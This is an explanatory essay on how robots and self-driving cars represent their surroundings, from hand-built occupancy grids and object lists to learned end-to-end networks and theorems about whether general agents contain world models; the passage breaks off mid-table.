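# Specifying the internal world model of robots with learned perception

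## How a hand-engineered robot represents its surroundings

A robot's internal world model is whatever inside the robot represents the state of its surroundings and how they change, and that its actions depend on. A self-driving car brakes because certain numbers in its computer represent a vehicle ahead. A robot arm closes its gripper at the coordinates its computer has stored for a cup. When these numbers are wrong, the action is usually wrong too, even if the motors and brakes work well.

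For decades, engineers wrote robots' world models by hand. They chose the variables, wrote the formulas that turn sensor readings into values, and defined the interfaces between programs. The representation in such a hand-engineered pipeline is explicit, meaning that its designers fixed what each variable means. In many robots, neural networks now do part or all of this work, and training, rather than a designer, determines much of what the robot represents. A common criticism of learned systems is that nobody can specify, audit, predict or verify their world models as engineers could with the older ones. Testing this claim requires exact definitions of those four verbs and a fair account of how well engineers could do each with the older robots.

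### From sensor readings to a world model

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical arrangement in a self-driving car. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. A localisation step combines the data with a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception then finds nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction extends their paths several seconds ahead. A planner uses all this to compute a trajectory, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. The planner works from this world model, not the raw data, so neither it nor the controller can take into account an object missing from the model.

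To build a world model from sensor data, a robot needs a sensor model, which is a formula for how likely each reading is given the true state of the world. In *Occupancy Grids*, an early text on probabilistic mapping, Elfes (2013) writes it as p(r | z), the probability density of reading r when the true distance is z. The version he used in most of his experiments had one term for the chance of detecting an object at each distance and another for how measurement noise varies with distance. His laboratory obtained both by calibration.

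State estimation uses the sensor model in reverse, to infer the state that probably caused the readings. One reading is seldom enough, so an estimator repeatedly moves its old estimate forward in time, then corrects it with a new reading. Suppose the first step puts the car ahead at 21.0 metres, with a standard error of 1 metre, and the radar then returns 20.4 metres, with a standard error of 0.5 metres. The Kalman filter, the usual method when motion is linear and errors follow a bell curve, weights each figure by the inverse of its squared standard error. The radar reading therefore counts four times as much as the predicted distance, and the new estimate is (21.0 + 4 × 20.4) / 5, or about 20.5 metres, with a standard error of 0.45 metres. Robots find their own position with the same two steps. Many estimate their position and a map of their surroundings together, because each depends on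 the other.

A hand-engineered robot usually represents moving things as a list, and walls, kerbs and other fixed obstacles as a map. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the typical world model of an automated vehicle as a list of objects, with one entry for each road user or other movable thing around it. An entry that the program carries forward from moment to moment, with its position, speed and class, is called a track. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Urmson et al. describe a world model that included both a static obstacle map and a list of moving vehicles. It belonged to Boss, the car that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles held by the American defence research agency DARPA.

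A robot may also have a map before it sets out. Elfes gives the example of a robot in a nuclear plant, which could use the building's blueprints as a first estimate and revise it with sensor data. Many self-driving cars similarly start with detailed road maps.

### One cell of an occupancy grid

The best-known map of obstacles is the occupancy grid, which Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced in 1985. It divides space into cells and stores the probability that each is occupied. Earlier robots had extracted line segments and surfaces from their data. Elfes thought the resulting models were sparse and brittle because the program had to choose a shape before it had enough evidence. A grid can represent uncertainty about whether a cell is occupied. After one reading from a perfect range sensor, the cells between the sensor and the measured point have probability 0, the cell at that point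 has 1, and the cells behind it stay at 1/2 because the robot has not yet observed them. The robot can then avoid unobserved space instead of treating it as empty.

*OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013), an open-source program for three-dimensional grids, starts each cell with a probability of 0.5 of being occupied. A laser beam that ends inside the cell counts as a hit, and one hit raises that probability to 0.7. To combine several readings, the program converts each probability p into log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.7 becomes 0.847. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then reduces to addition. Three hits give 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, which converts back to a probability of about 0.93 using p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

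| Hits in a row | Log-odds sum | Probability if the errors are independent | Probability if all hits share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 8.47 | 0.9998 | 0.70 |

The addition is correct only if the readings are independent given the true state of the cell, so a false hit on an empty cell must not make the next false hit more likely. Suppose the sensor returns a hit on 70 per cent of its readings of an occupied cell and on 30 per cent of its readings of an empty one, which is one way to arrive at the 0.7. If the errors are independent, an empty cell produces three false hits in a row 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If a polished wall deflects the beam in the same way each time, three false hits in a row occur 30 per cent of the time. The second and third hits then add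 no information and the probability should stay at 0.7, but the program keeps adding, and after ten such hits the stored value is close to certainty.

Occupancy grids also treat the cells as independent of one another. Elfes explains that a square map with m cells on a side has 2^(m²) possible configurations, which is too many to compare. He defends the simplification by arguing that one cell's occupancy does not in general cause another's, and that the maps are good enough for their tasks. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) disputes the first argument because solid objects extend over space, so an occupied cell makes an occupied neighbour much more likely. It adds that the readings also connect cells, since a laser beam that passed through one cell almost certainly passed through every cell before it. *Object-Oriented Grid Mapping in Dynamic Environments* (2023) criticises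 the same assumption because a reading from one end of a parked lorry is evidence about the cells at its other end, and the ordinary grid discards that evidence.

### Specify, audit, predict, verify

Specifying a world model means stating in advance which variables exist, what each stands for in the world, and how far each may be wrong. For the cell, the variable might stand for a cube of space, ten centimetres on a side, at given coordinates. Its value would be the probability that something solid fills any part of the cube. The limit on error might be that, after five readings from within ten metres, an occupied cube has a value below 0.5 in at most one case in 10,000. This limit is the easiest part for designers to leave out, and the probability in the cell does not replace it, because that probability can itself be wrong. A value of 0.93 is accurate only if about 93 per cent of all the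 cells that hold 0.93 turn out to be occupied. An object list needs more limits than a grid because its entries can be wrong in more ways. Hoss and colleagues distinguish errors of state (a speed estimate that is too low), existence (a road user that the system misses) and classification (a pedestrian labelled a cyclist).

*To audit* is to read what the robot represented at a given moment. With the grid, an engineer can open the log, find the cell, read 2.54 and trace that sum back to three particular laser returns. An early case on full-sized vehicles came from the 2007 Urban Challenge, where the MIT and Cornell robots collided at low speed. Readable variables did not prevent the collision, but the vehicles' logs were thorough enough for the two teams to reconstruct it afterwards. Their joint study, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008),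 found root causes in both teams' system designs.

*To predict* is to say what the robot will represent in conditions it has not yet met. Anyone with the grid's formula can compute a cell's value exactly from a given sequence of readings, but predicting that value in new conditions also requires knowing which readings the sensor will produce. For example, Hornung and colleagues assign an occupancy probability of 0.4, or log-odds of −0.4, to a cell that a beam passes through. If every beam passes through a glass door, five readings bring the cell's log-odds to −2.0, a probability of 0.12, and a planner may send the robot into the door. Foreseeing this requires knowing how lasers behave at glass as well as knowing the formula.

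*To verify* a world model is to show that it meets its specification in all the conditions the specification covers. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain, which includes the places, weather and speeds in which it should work. Verification by testing also requires ground truth, which is the actual state of the world or the best available record of it. A tape measure is enough for a wall, but the record for a pedestrian in traffic has to come from a better instrument, which has errors of its own. Supporting a claim of "at most one failure in 10,000" with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 independent trials, all typical of real use, without a single failure.

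A proof can replace some of these trials, but its conclusion is guaranteed only if its premises are true. The 2.7 per cent result about false hits above, for example, depends on premises that a single polished wall would violate.

Tests on recorded data also leave out the effect of a robot's actions on what it perceives. A robot on the road works in a closed loop, in which perception guides its actions and those actions change what it perceives next. If a car brakes for a phantom obstacle, it receives different images from then on, and the driver behind it sees something different too. In a recording, the images stay the same whatever the software under test would have done. Hoss and colleagues review only this open-loop testing, which has the practical advantage that many perception programs can run on the same data.

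### Where the hand-engineered model fell short

Very little in the classical literature meets the full standard. Engineers named their variables and said what each stood for, but they rarely stated limits on error. Elfes, for example, defended treating cells as independent by saying that, in his experience, the maps were adequate for the tasks, but he gave no bound on the error.

The choice of variables could itself cause failures. An occupancy grid records a concrete block and an empty cardboard box in the same way. Elfes allowed for grids whose cells might also record danger or reachability, but a person has to think of each property beforehand and supply a way to estimate it. Object lists can likewise omit whole categories. If a list includes only moving vehicles, a pedestrian is either misclassified or missing from the model. An omission of this kind contributed to the 2018 crash in Tempe,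 Arizona, where a self-driving test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road.

Hornung and colleagues keep each cell's log-odds between −2 and 3.5 (probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97) so that the map stays open to change. Each hit adds 0.85 and each miss subtracts 0.4, so a cell at the lower limit passes even odds on the third hit, and a cell at the upper limit falls below even odds on the ninth miss. If a scanner updates each cell ten times a second, a person who steps into clear space appears on the map as an obstacle after 0.3 seconds, and the obstacle remains for 0.9 seconds after the person has gone. Without the upper limit, a cell with a hundred hits would take 213 misses to clear. Hornung and colleagues chose these limits because they worked best in experiments on mapping mostly static places with laser scanners. A robot in a crowd would probably need different limits, but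 the program would not alert its designers to this.

Sensor models also simplified the physics. The laser model in OctoMap assumes that a beam ends at the surface of an obstacle and that the path to that point is clear. The first assumption can fail when the beam hits a raindrop, and the second when it passes through a pane of glass. Hoss and colleagues list poor weather and poor-quality reflections among the events that can trigger errors in a world model. The problem was worse with sonar. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Learning Grid Sensor Models*, the basic grid worked well in cluttered, rough-walled rooms, where most echoes came straight back, but "failed dramatically" between smooth walls, where the sound bounced repeatedly. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* discusses one map in which whole walls are missing because the program treated the lack of a direct echo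 as a sign of free space.

Some faults cannot be traced to a single part. When a laser scanner sweeps a flat surface at a shallow angle, one scan marks a cell as occupied, and the next scan's beams pass through that cell to reach a point further along the surface and mark it as free. This leaves holes in the mapped floor even though the scanner is accurate and the update rule is sound. Hornung and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule that a cell that registers a hit during a sweep cannot also register a miss in that sweep. They could do so because the holes were visible in the map and the map's variables had known meanings. Such repairs accumulate, though. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers spending years adding rules for rare traffic situations, which are practically endless.

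### Learning enters the pipeline

In 1990, researchers at Carnegie Mellon addressed the sonar problem by having a program learn the sensor model instead of writing it by hand. The program adjusted the pattern of evidence that each sonar reading added to the grid until the combined patterns produced a map of a training area that matched a hand-made map as closely as possible. Moravec (1998), in *2D sonar occupancy grid*, reports that the learned patterns produced a good reconstruction of an eight-metre hallway with mirror-like walls, even though more than half of the robot's 624 range readings there were too long or missing.

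This was training in the modern sense, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a program's numbers until its outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. The hand-made map supplied the right answers, or ground truth. The patterns suited that kind of building but might not have suited another. A difference between the conditions in training and in use is called a distribution shift.

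In 1990, training adjusted numbers inside a structure that people had designed, and each cell still stood for a known patch of floor. Designers specify far less of a neural network, which is a long formula made of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, called parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple curve. The intermediate numbers that a particular input produces are the network's activations. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and no designer assigns a meaning to each activation as Elfes did to each cell.

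Few recent robots are purely hand-engineered. Hoss and colleagues note that perception software in automated vehicles typically uses machine learning, even where its output is an object list that people designed. Engineers decide the form of the list, while a trained network largely determines which parts of an image become entries on it. End-to-end systems, which are trained as a whole from sensor input to action, need not contain such a list.

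## What training decides once perception is learned

Designs that use learned perception range roughly from those in which people name most of the world model's variables to those in which they name very few.

Suppose a car's front camera records a hen standing still at the edge of the road with one foot raised. A human driver might take the raised foot as a sign that the hen is about to cross. The car's planner can allow for this only if the steps between camera and planner preserve some information about the foot.

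### One frame through six designs

The most conservative design keeps the object list and fills it with a network called a detector, trained on images that people have labelled with the correct entries. For the hen, the detector might add an animal 12 metres ahead, 1.5 metres to the right of the lane, with a speed of zero. If the hen is in deep shadow, it may or may not get an entry, and an engineer can't tell which by reading the code. From the list onwards, the system works like a hand-engineered pipeline. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that detectors typically output only a box and a class label and drop the rest of the scene. The list has no field for the hen's raised foot, so the planner receives a stationary animal.

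Other designers train perception, prediction and planning together but still demand readable outputs along the way. The training procedure compares the planned path with the path a human driver took and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then adjusts the weights in every part of the network, back to the layers that first process the image. It treats each readable output in the same way, using labels that people supplied. In simplified form, it minimises

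L = L_plan + λ₁L_objects + λ₂L_map + …

where each L on the right is the error in one output and the designers choose the multipliers λ. Setting a multiplier to zero removes any pressure to get that output right.

The best-known example is UniAD, a research system from 2023. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a turning point because it organised detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction and occupancy around the final plan. Inside UniAD, the hen would become a vector, a row of learned numbers. One part of the network decodes that vector into a box, an output people specified, which is compared with the label during training. The next part receives the vector itself, and training determines what else the vector holds, which can include the raised foot if that information reduced the error.

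A hybrid design passes learned vectors between its parts and also produces structured outputs for other software to use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes the one behind its robotaxis, the Waymo Foundation Model. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines the camera frame with lidar, radar and earlier readings. It outputs objects and semantic attributes in a form that people defined, along with learned vectors called embeddings. In parallel, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini examines the camera images for things that can't be identified from geometry alone. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the model can signal that the car should turn round even if the lanes are clear. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, produce a map and generate trajectories. Waymo trains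 smaller networks of the same design to imitate the large ones, and the cars run these smaller networks.

In this hybrid, the hen's position could appear as an object while its raised foot was encoded in an embedding. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, suggests a finer division in which each object carries its own learned vector, as in a 2024 Waymo research paper. For a pedestrian, some of the numbers in that vector might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. If this inference is right, training decided much of what each object's entry contains, although people decided that each object would have one.

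Networks that go straight from pixels to action are not required to produce any particular output in between. Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN steered a vehicle this way in 1989. According to Kapse, its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a range-finder image of 8 by 32 points and one feedback value, for a total of 1,217 numbers. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 output units, nearly all of which encoded how sharply to turn. Everything ALVINN used to steer had to pass through those 29 intermediate units, and nobody had assigned them a meaning.

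Tesla's Full Self-Driving software works on the same principle at a much larger scale. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), estimated that 30 seconds of camera input comes to about two billion tokens, or small chunks of data. The network reduces them to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration commands. It no longer has to identify vehicles or road boundaries as an intermediate step, although Tesla can train it to output them as well. This design doesn't require the network to represent the hen separately from the rest of the scene.

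Robot arms increasingly use vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a verbal instruction to movements. For example, the image might show a mug on a table, and the instruction might be to put it on a shelf. OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, converts patches of the image and the words into vectors and passes them all through a language model. It outputs seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. People defined those seven numbers and wrote the instruction, which includes the word "mug", but no variable inside the network has to hold the mug's coordinates. Tesla uses a similar approach for its humanoid robot, Optimus, turning high-dimensional sensor data into a few movement commands.

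Some agents learn a separate model that predicts how their surroundings will change, and use it to choose actions. Dreamer, a family of such agents, compresses each frame into a latent state and learns to predict the next state from the current one and the action taken. It practises on imagined sequences during training, and then acts from its current state. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, has a version for robot arms that plans while the robot is working. It encodes the current frame x and a picture of the goal g, and searches for the movements a that minimise the distance

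‖P(E(x), a) − E(g)‖

where E is the learned encoder and P the learned predictor. The designers specified that there would be a predictor and what it was for. They did not name the variables it predicts. Guan and colleagues describe driving systems that compare candidate trajectories in a similar way, including World4Drive, which learns its latent states without any labels for perception. Such a system might imagine two futures for the hen's frame, one in which the car brakes and one in which it carries on, without any variable that stands for a hen.

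The phrase "world model" often means something else in this industry. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai use it to mean a simulator that generates video for training the company's driver-assistance system. The car does not plan with this simulator.

| Design | Example | What people name | What training determines | What the action is computed from |
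|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | A network that fills an object list | Categories, fields and the planner's inputs | Which pixels produce an entry | The object list |
| Joint training with supervised outputs | UniAD | Boxes, lanes, predicted paths, occupied space | The vectors that pass between parts | Mainly the vectors |
| Hybrid | Waymo Foundation Model | Objects, semantic attributes, road elements | The embeddings | Embeddings and structured outputs |
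| Pixels to action | ALVINN, Tesla | Sensor inputs and driving commands | Everything in between | Latent activations |
| Vision-language-action model | OpenVLA | Images, instruction and movement commands | Whatever stands for objects and places | Latent activations |
| Learned predictor | Dreamer, V-JEPA 2 | Inputs, actions, and a reward or goal | The state and how it changes | Latent states |

### What the companies claim

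Tesla once used an explicit modular approach because it was easier to debug. Elluswamy gave several reasons for dropping it, including two that concern the world model. He said that human values are hard to write in code, and added in a post quoted by qwagrox in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* that it is "easier to learn them from data". He also said that the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information, including how uncertain each measurement is.

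The hen is a variation on one of Elluswamy's own examples. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, February 2026) showed a Tesla waiting for a line of chickens, including a straggler, to cross the road. In a second clip, the car backed up and went around some geese that were just standing there. He argued that telling the two cases apart requires subtle cues, such as how the birds' legs move, and asked whether a modular system was supposed to include a "chicken leg detector". In a June talk with the same title, he called the boundaries between modules "artificial bottlenecks".

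Waymo draws the opposite conclusion about pure end-to-end driving. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, warns of "black box failures" in networks that turn raw pixels into steering commands, because it is hard to understand how they reach a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale of its operations. Axios reports no figures to support this, and notes that stricter standards would favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

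Waymo largely agrees with Tesla, though, that training should determine which details matter, such as the hen's raised foot. The August post recommends letting data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo also trains its model end to end, in the sense that errors in the final output are used to adjust every component. Understanding AI concludes that the differences are probably smaller than either company admits, and the published descriptions seem to support this. Both companies let training determine what the latent vectors encode, but Waymo also builds its car around structured outputs that other software can check, while Tesla treats such outputs as optional.

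Wayve, a British company, takes an approach closer to Tesla's. According to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall founded Wayve believing that one large network would outperform hand-coded modules. Wayve argues that a single network also adapts more easily to new cities. However, Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its architecture and could find no details of how it works. Wayve has also described an "Emergency Reflex" that can draw on additional types of sensor. Either feature would make the system less uniform than Wayve's case for a single network suggests.

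The three companies are at different stages. Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver. According to Elluswamy, by June 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis without human supervision in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and had supplied driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reports that Tesla put a few of its purpose-built Cybercabs into paid service in Austin in September, at a launch closed to the press and public. Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London the same month, with a human supervisor at the wheel. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that Wayve had authorisation for 15 vehicles and no date for removing the supervisors.

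We cannot tell from these records which architecture is safer. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar and use detailed maps, while Tesla's rely almost entirely on cameras, so any difference in crashes could come from the sensors. The cars also drive in different places and under different levels of supervision. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told the reporter Norihiko Shirouzu that he would not call either technology safer than the other.

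### What a fixed interface discards

Elluswamy is right that an object list discards information. Eight 5-megapixel cameras deliver 40 million pixels at every instant, while a list of fifty objects with ten numbers each has 500 numbers. But Tesla's network reduces its input to two numbers, so the dispute must be over who chooses what to keep and when, not over how much is discarded.

Discarding uncertainty is the clearest case of a harmful loss. Suppose a detector gives a 40 per cent chance that a dark shape is a pedestrian, but the list admits only objects above 50 per cent, so the planner receives a list that shows an empty road. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is better whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 1,000, so the discarded estimate could have changed the planner's decision. Designers can repair this loss by adding a probability to every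 entry. Elluswamy accepts that this is technically possible but doubts that it works well in practice, partly because the errors in one module depend on those in another. The worry seems reasonable, given that an occupancy grid counts the false hits on a polished wall as independent evidence.

The omission of the raised foot is harder to fix. A designer who hears about the hen can add a field for leg position, but the next case might depend on a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. A learned vector can encode both even if nobody thought of either, provided they helped reduce the training error.

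Training discards information, as a designed list does. Nothing in training pushes the network to keep a cue that made no difference in the training data, and the network may keep the wrong cue. Elluswamy gives the example of a network that learns to brake because tree branches are shaking. An engineer can see before the car is driven that a designed list has no field for legs, but usually discovers the same omission in a learned vector through testing or an accident.

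The argument from values supports less than Tesla concludes from it. The difficulty of coding values is a reason to learn the planner, but it doesn't determine what the planner should receive as input. Elluswamy's main example is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. It is hard to write down how bad a puddle is compared with a clear stretch of oncoming lane, but a planner could learn that trade-off from human drivers while still receiving a list with the puddle, the lane and the visible distance along it. Guan and colleagues cite PlanT, a learned planner that works from object-level representations.

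Learning also does not remove the need to write values down. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second phase of training for end-to-end driving, in which reinforcement learning rewards a network for keeping larger safety margins and driving smoothly. People have to write those rewards and decide how much each counts.

### Whether the planner uses the readable output

Engineers can compare a structured output with ground truth. If they know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether Waymo's encoder found them all without waiting for the car to make a bad decision. Waymo lists other uses, including efficient simulation, feedback signals for training and safety checks while the car is driving, and a separate onboard validation layer does some of those checks. Without a defined set of objects, each of these uses would need another source of the same information.

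End-to-end networks can have readable outputs too. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can output, on request, vehicles, traffic lights, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words. If the car parks too close to a white car, engineers can check the reconstruction to see whether the network got the geometry wrong. He says such checks can support guarantees about rare situations.

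How much engineers can conclude from an output they read depends on whether the robot's action relies on it. In Comma.ai's driving system, it does not. Goff and colleagues first train a network to predict lane lines, road edges, the position of the car ahead and the driver's future path. They then freeze it and feed two seconds of its internal features to a second network, which produces the desired curvature and acceleration. The predicted lane lines and road edges are used only for display, not for steering. They are still informative, because training to predict them shaped the features from which the car steers. But the display and the steering are computed separately from those features, so one can be right while the other is wrong.

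Some of UniAD's readable outputs affect its driving more directly than others. Its planner works mainly from learned vectors, but a final step uses the predicted occupancy map to move the path away from space that other road users are predicted to fill, so an error in that map can change where the car goes. The decoded box around a vehicle does not directly affect the path, although a fault in the underlying vector might cause errors in both.

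Tesla's extra outputs resemble comma.ai's lane lines. In October 2025 Elluswamy said that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary. In February he added that Tesla can attach its reasoning outputs for training and detach them for driving. A correct reconstruction therefore shows that the network's activations contained the right geometry, but not that the network used it to steer.

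The case is stronger for Waymo's hybrid, because its structured outputs are part of the system that drives. But the world decoder also receives embeddings, and a trajectory could depend on those and very little on the object list. Engineers could test this by deleting an object from the list, holding the embeddings fixed, and checking whether the trajectory changes. Neither of Waymo's posts reports such a test.

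## Whether a robot trained only to act has a world model

Specifying a robot's world model assumes that the robot has one. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot can behave intelligently without one. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep sensing its surroundings and reacting to them instead of relying on an internal copy.

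A robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever its bumper touches something can cover much of a room without storing where the furniture is. It also has no map that can go out of date. An occupancy grid can show a person for almost a second after they have left, while a robot that reacts only to its latest range reading can move at once. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) dispute Brooks's conclusion for general agents but accept that later work has largely supported him. Networks trained only to act, including the vision-language-action models RT-2 and π0, handle a wide range of tasks without a separate model of the world.

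Brooks's proposal works best when the sensors can detect everything that matters. A pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van produces no reading, so a car that slows for her must have kept some information from earlier frames. Whether that information amounts to a world model depends on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term loosely and that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can count as an implicit model.

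### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent always knows the current state and can reach any state from any other. It assumes that P depends only on the current state and action and does not change over time.

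A goal is a set of states to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a chain, and the number of links is the depth, n. They can also be alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance possible. This condition is called a regret bound. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. For n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine every P with an error of at most

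√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.11 at depth 41 and 0.034 at depth 401. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error limit at depth 401 is 0.0024, so even an estimate of zero falls within it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. For a car, these could include a child running out from behind a van.

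A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals must be met immediately after its first action can be optimal even if nothing about P can be inferred from its choices. The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good whatever P is, so observing the choices cannot narrow P down. Brooks's position could therefore still hold for robots that only need to get the next step right.

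### Recovering one probability

Suppose that closing a robot's gripper around a mug succeeds with probability 0.7. A tester who doesn't know this number, and can't look inside the robot, can recover it by offering pairs of goals. The robot starts away from the mug and may do either of two things:

- close its gripper once, then go to the mug and succeed in at most k of ten grasps
- open its gripper once, then go to the mug and succeed in more than k of ten grasps

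The opening move only signals which goal the robot is pursuing. The tester records that move, skips the grasps, and repeats the question with a higher k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Open |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Open |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Close |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Close |

An optimal robot switches at k = 7. The procedure subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of grasps, which gives 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. More grasps would give a closer estimate but require deeper goals, and ten grasps already make a goal of depth 21. The switching point is less certain for a less competent robot. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

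Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, so they did not meet the regret bound. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered model still fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. But these agents chose their actions by planning with a learned transition model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. That is weaker evidence about agents trained only to act.

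### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so at δ = 0.5 its choices may carry no information. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. In a worked case with P = 0.35, 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, the estimate can be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

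Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The tester can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the mug, three successes in a row (0.34) are more likely than one failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. From an optimal robot's two choices, the tester can infer that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals refer to real states and have no deadline. After the opening move, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It only has to know which goal is more likely to be achieved, and it may achieve that goal without knowing it has. If the goals referred to observations, an optimal agent in a world that always looks the same would not need to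 know P at all. That version may be closer to robotics, where training usually relies on what sensors record.

### From the theorem to a real robot

The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the true state, but a robot has to infer the state from camera images. The theorem therefore does not show whether a robot represents a dark shape as a pedestrian or a shadow.

Real policies also lack a proven regret bound, and most pursue few goals. ALVINN, the 1989 road-following network, had no input for a goal. OpenVLA accepts written instructions, but training on requests such as "put the mug on the shelf" gives little reason to expect it to respond sensibly to "succeed in at most six of ten grasps". The proof needs competence on only a small set of goals, but they are of this odd kind. The proof also assumes that the robot can always return to an earlier state, which it cannot do after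 breaking a mug or crashing a car.

Even where the theorem applies, the robot need not store the model recovered from its behaviour. Suppose a programmer writes down the robot's opening move for each k from 0 to 10. Querying this list gives the same estimate of 0.65, although the list contains no probability and no description of a mug. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that they prove a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

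Engineers investigating a crash usually need the stored kind of world model, because they want to know what the car represented at that moment. They look for it with probes, which are small models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. They also need to find the car's errors, whereas the theorem concerns how closely the recovered model matches the real world. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, but this variant assumes that the agent has such a model and acts consistently with it.

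### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true world model was a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Given only an origin and a destination, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of pairs that were new to it.

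Nearly all the turns the networks proposed were legal, but Vafa and colleagues show that this can be weak evidence of a world model. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used two stricter tests. The compression test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same onward routes are legal after both, so the network should accept the same ones. The distinction test uses two different situations and measures how well the network identifies the onward routes that are legal in one but not the other. Recall is the share of these routes that the network identifies, and precision is the share of the differences it identifies that are real.

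| Trained on | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
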